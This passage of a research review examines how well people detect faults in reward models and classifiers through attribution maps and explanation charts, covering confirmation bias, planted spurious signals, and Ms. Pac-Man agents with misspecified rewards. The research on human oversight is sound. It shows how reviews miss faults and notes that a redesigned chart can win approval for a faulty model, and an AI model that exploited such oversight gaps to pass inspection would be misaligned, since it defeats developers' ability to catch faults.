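To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs and an image classifier that had misclassified 59 of them. Participants chose which of two labels the AI had given each photograph. The answers of 41 people who saw no maps served as the prior. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions that mattered for each label, and the averages of their drawings served as the expected maps. The researchers then used the theory to predict the answers of 46 people who did see the AI's maps.

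Without maps, people expected the AI to give the true label 73% of the time. They predicted its answer correctly for about 86% of the photographs it got right but only 33% of those it got wrong. With maps, the accuracy of their predictions was about 83% and 47%, respectively. So the maps helped people recognise the AI's mistakes, but they still did slightly worse than chance on those photographs. The maps made people's predictions less accurate for 33 of the 89 photographs.

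The theory's predictions for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy. Much of this correlation probably comes from the prior, since some photographs were easier than others even without a map. The full model's mean squared error was 0.014 lower than that of the prior alone, and 0.005 lower than that of a version that compared the maps by simple pixel differences. These gains are modest, though the researchers had registered the comparisons before collecting the data. They relaxed their rule for excluding careless drawings because it would have removed 82% of one group, but the original rule gave similar results.

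### A sensible map from a faulty reward model

The same formula can describe a reviewer who is deciding whether a reward model follows the intended rule or a particular faulty one. Dividing the belief in one rule by the belief in the other removes the sum and gives

odds after the map = odds before the map × exp[λ(s₁ − s₂)]

The odds are for the intended rule against the faulty one, s₁ is the map's similarity to what the reviewer would draw for the intended rule, and s₂ is its similarity to what they would draw for the faulty rule. The table uses the 73% prior from Yang and colleagues' experiment, invented similarities, and λ = 3.

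| What the map looks like | s₁ | s₂ | Belief in the intended rule after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| More like the intended rule | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Equally like both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| More like the faulty rule | 0.3 | 0.8 | 38% |

The middle row fits Tien and colleagues' feeding robot. The intended rule and the learned one both depend on the positions of the spoon and mouth, so a reviewer would draw much the same map for each and learn nothing from the real map. The same would happen with an occlusion map of a reward that has the wrong sign. The first row could apply to a faulty model if the attribution method highlights whatever is visually prominent. The map would then make the reviewer more confident in the wrong verdict.

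In the last row, the map clearly favours the faulty rule, but the reviewer still gives the intended one a 38% chance. With these numbers, s₂ has to exceed s₁ by about 0.33 before the reviewer considers the fault more likely than not.

A fault that the reviewer has never thought of is even harder to detect, because it doesn't appear in the sum and so no map can make the reviewer believe in it. People may sense that a map looks wrong without having an alternative in mind, but the theory has no term for this. Yang and colleagues tested the theory only on classifications with two labels, so applying it to reward rules is speculative.

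The theory also predicts false alarms when a sound model relies on cues that the reviewer wouldn't use. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that a task may have several valid solutions, some of which seem implausible to people, and they describe judging maps against human expectations as a form of confirmation bias.

### Advice and explanations that agree with the user

Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, notes that people may become more confident in their first guess when an AI agrees with it, even if other explanations remain plausible, and may discount advice that contradicts it.

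In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied confirmation bias in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on screen. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's mistaken first estimate, the expert's final answer tended to agree more closely with the AI, and confidence generally rose when the two agreed. Some of this agreement may not reflect bias, since an expert who repeated the first estimate would also end up close to an AI estimate that matched it.

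The experts worked against a timer on half the images. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to worsen the bias, but it seemed to weaken the bias while increasing overall reliance on the AI.

Their review of earlier work includes a study by Rosenbacke, in which almost no physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it. These cases made up two thirds of all errors. It also includes a study by Wysocki and colleagues, in which people used AI explanations to justify their initial decisions about COVID-19 patients but kept their original beliefs when the explanations disagreed. That study is closer to visual inspection because it involved explanations as well as advice.

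In many other studies, explanations made no measurable difference. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps quite often had no effect or even made performance worse. When people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer, maps usually helped only if the AI was wrong, which is similar to Yang and colleagues' result, but they usually helped people judge the image themselves only if the AI was right. The attribution method made surprisingly little difference. Müller also notes that saliency maps often increased people's trust in the AI without improving their performance.

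### Attempts to reduce the bias

One suggestion is to have reviewers write down what they expect before they see the picture. The evidence for this is indirect and not encouraging. In a second experiment by Xiong, Stokes and colleagues, 300 people rated their beliefs at the start instead of the end. The effect of belief on their estimates was almost the same (0.025 per point, compared with 0.024 when beliefs were rated at the end). The researchers changed the order to check when beliefs formed, not to reduce bias. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study also made their own judgements before seeing the AI's estimate, and false confirmation still occurred, but the study had no comparison group that saw the estimate straight away. Writing down a prediction could still stop reviewers from claiming afterwards that they had expected whatever they saw.

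Telling people to ignore what they know didn't work in the experiments with the polling story. Hiding the labels might work better. Xiong, Stokes and colleagues suggest having readers form an impression from the data before they see the labels, but their participants had already judged the same plots without labels and were still biased when the labels appeared, perhaps because they didn't recognise the plots. Hiding labels would be easy on a plot of reward over time but not on an attribution map over a photograph, where the reviewer has to recognise the objects.

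Listing alternative rules would address the problem of reviewers never considering the actual fault. But Yang and colleagues' participants saw the alternative label on every trial and still predicted only 47% of the AI's mistakes with the maps. The experiment had no condition without the alternative, so it can't show whether listing it helped. Telling reviewers which fault to look for is a stronger form of this intervention, but someone reviewing a real reward model usually can't have that information.

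The most promising results come from changing the display. Boger and Franconeri reduced the share of people who missed an improbable fact about two phones from 58% to 32% by rearranging the same four bars. In a smaller, exploratory experiment with the shrinking child, the share fell from 44% to zero. Boger and Franconeri knew which bars to put together. A developer looking for an unknown fault would not, but could show several arrangements. Anderson and colleagues grouped their reward bars by action, which makes it easy to compare reward types within an action. A second chart, grouped by reward type, would make it easier to notice that the agent expects a better score for damaging a friendly fort than for leaving it alone.

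Reviewers might benefit in the same way from seeing a contrasting attribution map from a model known to be sound. Achara and colleagues' software makes a similar comparison automatically. But Boger and Franconeri used bar charts, so their results don't show whether a contrasting map would reduce confirmation bias.

Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri also recommend outside criticism and combining several people's readings, but acknowledge that these ideas need testing. Combining readings should help when reviewers notice different things, but it won't help much if they all share the same mistaken belief about what the reward should look like.

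### Why reviewers need expectations

Critics of the gorilla experiment object that expectations also make discoveries possible. *The data-hypothesis relationship* questions whether finding an irrelevant gorilla resembles a scientific insight, and compares missing it to a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. *Data bias* argues that data have no meaning without a hypothesis or theory, so a falling apple is interesting only to someone with a question about it. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* discusses the well-known basketball video in which viewers counting passes miss a person in a gorilla suit, and makes the related point that viewers looking for the gorilla would presumably miscount the passes.

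Yanai and Lercher reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that exploring data and testing hypotheses each have strengths and weaknesses, and that exploration produces many false ideas. The false reports of a gorilla in *Jurassic Mark* are an example.

The critics are right that a reviewer without expectations can't tell a fault from a feature. Michaud and colleagues' gridworld maps, for example, were surprising only to someone who knew the environment's code. In Yang and colleagues' theory, if a reader has no idea what map each rule should produce, the likelihoods are equal and seeing the map doesn't change the reader's beliefs. Reviewers can't rely on the picture to supply the missing expectations, either. *Do You See What I See?* (2024) found that the patterns people noticed without a guiding task often didn't match what a chart was meant to communicate, even when its design followed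 best practice.

But knowing what a sound reward should depend on is different from believing that this particular reward is sound. In the formula, the knowledge affects the likelihood and the belief affects the prior. A developer could therefore describe the task and the intended behaviour to reviewers in detail but withhold the model's test scores and colleagues' opinions of it. This should make a mismatch easier to recognise without making reviewers more reluctant to report it, though none of these experiments tested the combination.

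## Experiments on finding planted faults in classifiers

Most experiments on whether people can find a planted fault used classifiers instead of reward models, but they are still the largest body of direct evidence on fault detection. Researchers mostly recorded participants' ratings or predictions rather than asking for a verdict of "faulty" or "sound", so the results give only a rough idea of hit rates and false alarm rates.

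### Wolves in the snow

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions after seeing the same photographs with explanations from LIME. This method divides an image into segments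 and estimates how much each one affects the classifier's answer.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The share of students who noticed the shortcut rose from 44% to 93% after the explanations. Only two students then failed to mention the snow, but three still trusted the classifier, so at least one student trusted it despite having noticed the shortcut.

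These are the best results in the literature on planted faults, but the conditions were favourable. The ten photographs included two mistakes that strongly suggested the classifier was relying on snow. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same pictures again with the question in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues also didn't show the students a sound classifier, so we don't know how many would have said it relied on the background when it didn't.

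### Predicting a biased model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used huskies and wolves again, but with a separate group for each type of explanation, which avoids the problem of the second look. They recruited 1,150 people online. Their three main experiments used the 723 who passed their checks, about 240 per experiment.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some groups saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map could help only by teaching people a rule they could apply to new images. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of whatever stood out visually in each photograph, which software computed without using the classifier. This control shows whether people do better simply because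 a colourful overlay makes them pay more attention.

The second experiment used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and the third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. In the husky and fox experiments, the classifier mislabeled half of the images, so people who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would score about 50%. The table shows the percentage of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

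| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map computed without the classifier | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, was the only method that beat the no-map group by a statistically clear margin for both the huskies and the leaves. Grad-CAM and occlusion did so only for the huskies, and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients only for the leaves. The control map made little difference in either experiment, so the maps' benefit came from information about the classifier.

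None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which features of those parts. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their length, colour or outline. In support of this, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Snow and grass look very different, so knowing which region the classifier uses is almost enough to identify its rule.

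Many faults in reward functions probably resemble the fox case more than the snow case. The feeding robot's reward model, for example, attended to the right objects but measured the gap between them wrongly. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, similarly reports that attribution maps were sufficient for identifying biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

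Colin and colleagues also compared people's scores with a standard computational measure of faithfulness, similar to the blurring test that Binder and colleagues used to compare attribution methods. The measure did not predict which maps helped people, and the relationship may have been slightly negative. A developer therefore can't rely on this measure to choose the best map for reviewers.

The task was easier than a real review in one way, because participants knew they had to work out the classifier's rule and had 15 examples to learn from. A participant who correctly predicted "wolf" for every snowy picture had understood the shortcut, but nobody asked participants whether a classifier that used it was fit for use.

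### Deciding whether a model is ready to sell

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did ask for this type of judgement. They told 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the classifier's answers and attribution maps. They rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

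Each participant rated a working classifier and four faulty setups. In the first, the researchers replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights. In the second, they trained it on random labels. In the third, they gave a working classifier images of dog breeds that were not in its training data. In the fourth, they trained the classifier on photographs where each breed always appeared against the same background, such as beagles in a canyon and pugs on a highway.

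Participants rejected the first three setups mainly because the answers were wrong. Anyone who knows dogs can see that a beagle is not a pug, and the maps added little. This weakens the experiment as evidence about reward models, because an incorrect reward of 0.7 for a robot's movement is harder to spot than a mislabelled beagle.

The background fault is the more informative case, because a classifier that has learned to recognise canyons instead of beagles will still label every beagle in a canyon correctly. With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the faulty classifier and 4 for the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both classifiers. The mean ratings show the difference between the methods more clearly.

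| Attribution map | Average rating of the sound classifier | Average rating of the background classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

People who saw the first two types of map clearly preferred the sound classifier. Those who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated the faulty one slightly higher, although these maps were also supposed to reveal the background. In the researchers' computational tests, Integrated Gradients matched the ideal map of a planted background about as well as the other two methods, which is another sign that such tests don't predict what people will notice.

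Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models using the maps and relied mainly on the classifier's answers. This is true of the first three setups but too pessimistic about the background classifier. For every type of map, most participants explained their rating of that classifier by saying the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The researchers are right that participants were less decisive about this fault than the others, and some still recommended the classifier.

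Even so, the experiment can't show how much the maps contributed, because it had no group without them. The dog photographs for the background classifier contained the planted backgrounds, so a tester who saw a beagle pasted into a canyon might have become suspicious even without seeing a map.

In the paper's computational experiments, the maps couldn't reveal mislabelled training data. The researchers trained a classifier of birds and dogs on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. For a mislabelled photograph, they compared the map from this classifier with the map from one that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Reward models trained on human comparisons presumably also learn from some mistaken answers, and maps may be just as unhelpful for finding them.

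### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2020 experiment left open whether people would find a fault they had not been led to expect. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) addressed this question with computational tests and a new experiment on people.

The experiments used three spurious signals, planted in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The signals were a small text tag with a hospital's name, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

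The researchers then checked whether each classifier had learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the signal and that the classifier had assigned to another class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class associated with it. They counted a classifier as faulty if more than 85% of the images switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. This test establishes which classifiers are faulty much more firmly than most studies do, and developers could use it on a reward model when they suspect that the model relies on a particular feature.

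Three measures compare attribution maps from the faulty and sound classifiers:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty classifier's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value means that the map exposes the fault.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two classifiers' maps of an image without the signal. A high value means that a reviewer who sees only ordinary images has little chance of noticing anything.
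- The false-alarm measure compares the two classifiers' maps of an image that contains the signal. A high value means that a sound classifier looks much like a faulty one.

All three use a standard index of visual similarity. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the values for gradient maps of the hand X-rays.

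| Measure | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The maps revealed the tag fairly well but not the blur. The other attribution methods and the other two sets of images gave the same result. A blurred background has no outline for the maps to highlight, and even a reviewer who knew about the blur would have struggled to confirm it from them.

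The false-alarm values for the tag are worrying. On the hand X-rays, the two classifiers' maps resembled each other more when the tag was present (0.51) than when it was absent (0.37). On the dog photographs, the sound classifier's gradient maps even matched the ideal map of the fault slightly better (0.76) than the faulty classifier's did (0.71). A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would have had no reason to judge the classifier faulty rather than sound, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

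Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that the maps give no sign of a fault when the signal is unknown, though their numbers don't support this very well. Guided Backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for the tag, which fits the conclusion, but the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42. By the researchers' own guide, those scores mean weak similarity or barely more, so with these methods the faulty classifier's maps of ordinary images looked quite different from the sound classifier's.

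That difference may still not help a reviewer. Two sound classifiers trained from different random starting weights might also produce different maps, and the researchers don't report how much their sound classifiers' maps differed from one another. A reviewer also usually has only one model, with no sound version to compare it to. This measure therefore can't establish the conclusion, though it may well be correct.

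The paper covers two other types of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user chooses and illustrates with example images. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected an answer. Both revealed the tag when the researchers tested for it directly. But TCAV scores for ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, looked much the same in faulty and sound classifiers, so a user who never thought to test for the tag would have learned nothing about it.

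One possible solution is to let software propose the concepts. A method called ACE does this by cutting images into segments, but in the researchers' tests, segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Warned and blinded reviewers

For the human experiment, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, again from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control group saw only the classifier's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

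| Explanation | Blinded, sound model | Blinded, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations was effective for blinded participants, and that only TCAV was effective for participants who had been warned. They judged this by whether participants rejected the faulty model, and TCAV's median of 2 among warned participants is the only one below the middle of the scale.

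But explanations did lower blinded participants' approval of the faulty model, though not enough to produce a rejection. Without an explanation, participants gave the sound and faulty models the same median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the sound model's median stayed at 4 and the faulty model's fell to 3, a result the researchers mark as statistically significant. A developer who saw half the reviewers answer "neither yes nor no" might investigate further or release the model anyway.

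Whether this counts as detection depends on which ratings count as a flag. If ratings of 3 or below count, at least half of the blinded SmoothGrad users flagged the faulty model and at most half flagged the sound one. If only 1 and 2 count, at most half flagged the faulty model, and possibly far fewer. Medians don't allow a more precise estimate, so this experiment doesn't provide a hit rate, even though its design is close to what is needed to measure one.

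The influential training images also lowered the faulty model's median from 4 to 3 among blinded participants, but the sound model's median fell by the same amount. People apparently became more doubtful in general. Without the sound model for comparison, the drop would have looked like success in detecting the fault.

The same comparison casts doubt on the effect of the warning. With TCAV, the warning lowered the median rating from 3 to 2 for the faulty model and from 4 to 3 for the sound one, so the gap stayed at one point. With SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither median. These figures suggest that the warning made participants stricter with every model rather than better at telling faulty models from sound ones. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so they could miss a real improvement that the full distribution of ratings would show.

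Warned participants in the control group, who saw no explanation, gave the faulty model a median score of 4 and the sound one a median of 3, although the faulty model should have scored lower. This may be chance, or the faulty model's answers may have looked more convincing because the signal made the right class easy to identify. Either way, the warning didn't help people who saw only the answers.

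TCAV may have led to the lowest rating because each of its scores is for a named concept. If a chart shows that the classifier depends heavily on a stripe, the reviewer doesn't have to interpret a bright patch. But somebody must first put the stripe on the list of concepts, so the display reveals much of what a blinded reviewer would have to discover.

### Charts of an unfair loan model

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested charts rather than attribution maps, using a model that recommends whether to grant a loan. The charts show the effect of a few named features, such as age and hours worked, so they are closer than image overlays to the bar charts and plots a developer might use to display a reward function.

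The model used five features, including sex, and in a test set it recommended loans for 24% of men but 1.4% of women. The 818 participants, mostly non-experts, each looked at seven decisions. One of these decisions was shown as a comparison between a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different outcomes. After each decision, participants answered questions about how the model worked, whether it was fair and how much they trusted it.

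The first 438 participants each saw one of six charts from five existing tools. LIME's bar chart led to the best understanding of the model, with an average score of 41.2, and Anchors led to the worst, with 23.0. Ceteris-paribus profiles, which plot how the model's output would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same, received the lowest scores for perceived bias and the most trust. This is a concern for reward inspection because a plot of reward against one feature of the state has the same form.

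People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (r = −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues traced this to perceived bias. In their statistical model, each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, these give a loss of about 0.63 points of trust for each extra point of understanding. Once they accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no clear effect on trust.

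The other 380 participants took part in controlled experiments, which used pairs of charts or models that differed in one respect. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Change | Effect on perceived bias | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
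| Redesigning the chart to make bias less apparent | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Printing the values also improved understanding by 0.68 standard deviations, so this easy change seems worth making. Its effect on bias detection was small. If the scores were normally distributed, a random person who saw the values would perceive more bias than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Both groups looked at the same unfair model, so the experiment can't show whether the values made people more accurate or just more suspicious.

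The second row is the best test of accuracy, because the model itself changed. By the same calculation, a randomly chosen person who saw the unfair model would perceive more bias than one who saw the fairer model only about 59% of the time. This was even though the researchers had built the chart from the most helpful parts of existing tools, and most people have heard of this type of bias. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory simply because its inputs included sex and age, which is a false alarm in this setting.

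The third experiment changed only the chart. One version had extra plots that appeared when people pointed at a feature, and the other had fewer elements. The busier chart lowered perceived bias by almost as much as making the model fairer had, but it hardly changed understanding. A developer could therefore win approval for a faulty model by redesigning the chart, perhaps without intending to. A fair comparison of two reward models would have to show both in the same format.

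Participants' own interests seemed to matter more than any of these changes. When they thought the model would give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them, trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher and perceived bias 0.98 lower. This is a correlation, and people who already trusted the model may have been more likely to expect a favourable decision. Still, it is a reason not to leave review of a reward model to people who benefit from its approval.

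### When people find the fault

In Müller's review of user studies, saliency maps helped most consistently with finding bugs and biases. This conclusion rests partly on the experiments above. Of the eight publications Müller cites for it, one is the wolf study, one is by Colin and colleagues, and two are by Adebayo and colleagues. Two others relied on professional developers' reports of how they use the maps.

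Across all tasks, Müller counted 47 studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies had different results in different conditions.

The clearest requirement for finding a planted fault is that it be visible. People did well with snow and fairly well with artificial backgrounds, both of which take up a large, separate part of the image and are easy to name. Even visible faults can be hard to find when they are close to the legitimate evidence. Müller describes work by Kim and colleagues in which saliency maps sometimes failed to show people whether a classifier relied on an image's content or on a caption printed in it.

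The reviewer also needs to see inputs that contain the fault. Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected signal by drawing maps for images that include it, and for the class that goes with it. A blinded reviewer sees such images only by chance. If a signal appears in 2% of images, a reviewer who looks at ten random maps has an 18% chance of seeing the signal, and one who looks at 100 has an 87% chance. Most experiments avoided this problem by putting the fault in the images they showed participants, so their results are probably better than random sampling would produce.

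A warning can help with this, because a reviewer who suspects a hospital tag can pick out the images that have one. The experiments give less support to the idea that a warning helps people judge the same pictures more accurately. Adebayo and colleagues' ratings suggest that a warning mostly makes reviewers stricter. In a study by Achtibat and colleagues that Müller describes, saliency maps were useful for recognising that a model relied on an artefact but less useful for recognising that it didn't. Warned reviewers might therefore struggle to recognise a sound model.

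A specific warning can also narrow the search. Müller reports that professional developers in Balayn and colleagues' interviews tended not to look for other problems after finding an apparent one, sometimes from only a few images.

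## Experiments on recognising what an agent is rewarded for

The experiments closest to reward inspection asked people to identify the reward an agent was pursuing, or to judge an agent trained on a known reward. People did well when they could read a small reward function directly, but much worse with most explanations of a trained agent. Nearly all of these experiments gave people a list of answers to choose from, whereas a blinded reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has listed.

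### Four Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward function:

- Eat Dots: 1 for each dot eaten.
- Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts: 1 for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while a pill has turned it blue.
- Survive: 0.5 for every step the agent stays alive.
- Lose a Life: −0.5 for every step the agent stays alive, so it does best to die quickly.

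The last of these, which has the wrong sign, is the closest to a misspecified reward. Towers and colleagues included it to see whether people could recognise a goal that makes no sense to a human player.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed one moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

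| Explanation | What it shows | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video | How the agent played on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Reward plot and text | The reward the agent expects on each of its next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Action description | A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influence the next action | 22.5% |

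Five of the 100 participants got at least three of the four saliency map questions right, which is the number expected from guessing. With videos, 44 participants got at least three right. The best participant got only 9 of the 16 questions right overall.

The two more successful explanations cover what happens over many steps, while the other two cover a single action. This probably matters because one action can serve several goals. An agent that turns left might be heading for a dot or avoiding a ghost, and a map of what influenced the turn won't necessarily show which.

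The result for videos supports watching an agent's behaviour, but a developer can do this only after training an agent, and reward inspection is supposed to avoid the need for that training. The experiment also had no group that saw the game screen without an explanation, so the scores can be compared only with guessing. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, and Towers and colleagues regret not checking people's attention throughout. Clearer instructions might have raised the scores somewhat.

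### Why people confused the goals

One goal raised the average for the reward plots. People recognised Lose a Life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. Lose a Life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign of the rewards alone. To tell the others apart, they had to work out how large and how frequent the rewards should be under each goal.

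The sign of the reward would be a weaker clue outside the quiz. Designers often penalise an agent slightly for every step so that it finishes quickly. This works in a maze that ends at the exit, but in Ms. Pac-Man it teaches the agent to die quickly. A reviewer who sees a negative reward curve needs to know how a run can end before deciding whether anything is wrong.

With videos, people mostly confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. Of 100 answers about the Eat Dots agent, 41 were right and 46 said its goal was to eat energy pills and ghosts. For the Lose a Life agent, 45 were right, 28 said energy pills and ghosts, and 21 said it was trying to survive. The energy pills and ghosts answer is understandable, since agents rewarded for dying and agents rewarded for eating ghosts both have reason to approach ghosts. The survival answer is more worrying for fault detection, because about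 a fifth of the answers said that an agent with a reversed reward had the goal its designer would have wanted.

Participants shown the action descriptions recognised Survive 46.5% of the time, partly because they chose it often whatever the agent was doing. They chose it in 144 of 400 answers overall, and about 33% of the time when the agent had one of the other three goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose a life. This would fit Yang and colleagues' theory that people expect an AI to do the sensible thing. However, participants chose Lose a Life 86 times and Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts only 59 times, so a preference for sensible goals can't be the whole explanation.

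With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think this is because people and the network disagree about which features matter for a given goal, so a faithful map leads people to the wrong goal. That could well be true, but the pattern is weak evidence for it, because random guessing would produce the same pattern about 32% of the time. The clearest sign of a systematic error is that people mistook the Lose a Life agent for one that was eating dots in 37 of 100 answers.

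### Confidence and accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The table combines the top two ratings, "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Answers given with confidence | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% |
| Reward plot and text | 45% | 37% |
| Action description | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% |

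People were confident in almost half of their answers about saliency maps, and those answers were no better than guesses. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only for videos, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones (excluding the five answers rated "very unconfident"). With action descriptions, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to accuracy. They rated the reward plots lowest for ease and understanding, although the plots came second in accuracy. They rated the action descriptions almost as highly as the videos. Participants who took longer over the survey did somewhat better (r = 0.325), but knowledge of AI or of the game didn't clearly predict accuracy. A developer who acted only on reviewers' confident verdicts would therefore gain little, except perhaps with videos.

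### Earlier tests of saliency maps and reward bars

Videos are much less useful when a faulty agent plays well. In 2017, Greydanus and colleagues created such a case in Breakout by adding "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed the move an expert agent would make. They trained one agent with these hints and another with random pixels in their place, so the second had to learn from the game itself. Both played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching.

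They then asked 31 students which agent had the more robust strategy, first after watching plain videos and again after watching the same videos with saliency maps.

| | Chose the sound agent | Chose the agent that used hints | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| Videos with saliency maps | 18 | 8 | 5 |

After seeing the maps, 21 students said that the faulty agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. At least three of them therefore noticed the shortcut but didn't pick the other agent as more robust, a mismatch that also appeared in the wolf experiment.

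This is a good result for saliency maps, but the task was fairly easy. The students compared two agents side by side, and the multiple-choice questions may have drawn their attention to the pixels. Everyone saw the maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice. The fault was also in what the agent looked at rather than in its reward function, because the researchers trained both agents to copy the expert.

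Greydanus and colleagues also describe how a map led them to a problem with a reward. Several of their partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents paid no attention to the ghosts, which prompted the researchers to examine the game's rewards. They noticed that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. People can infer that getting caught is bad, but the agent apparently couldn't learn this from such sparse rewards. The map didn't show the missing penalty, but it gave people who knew the game a reason to check the reward function.

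Two years later, Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps with reward bars. They brought 124 people with no background in AI into a laboratory for two hours. One group saw only the strategy game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 points in the game, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

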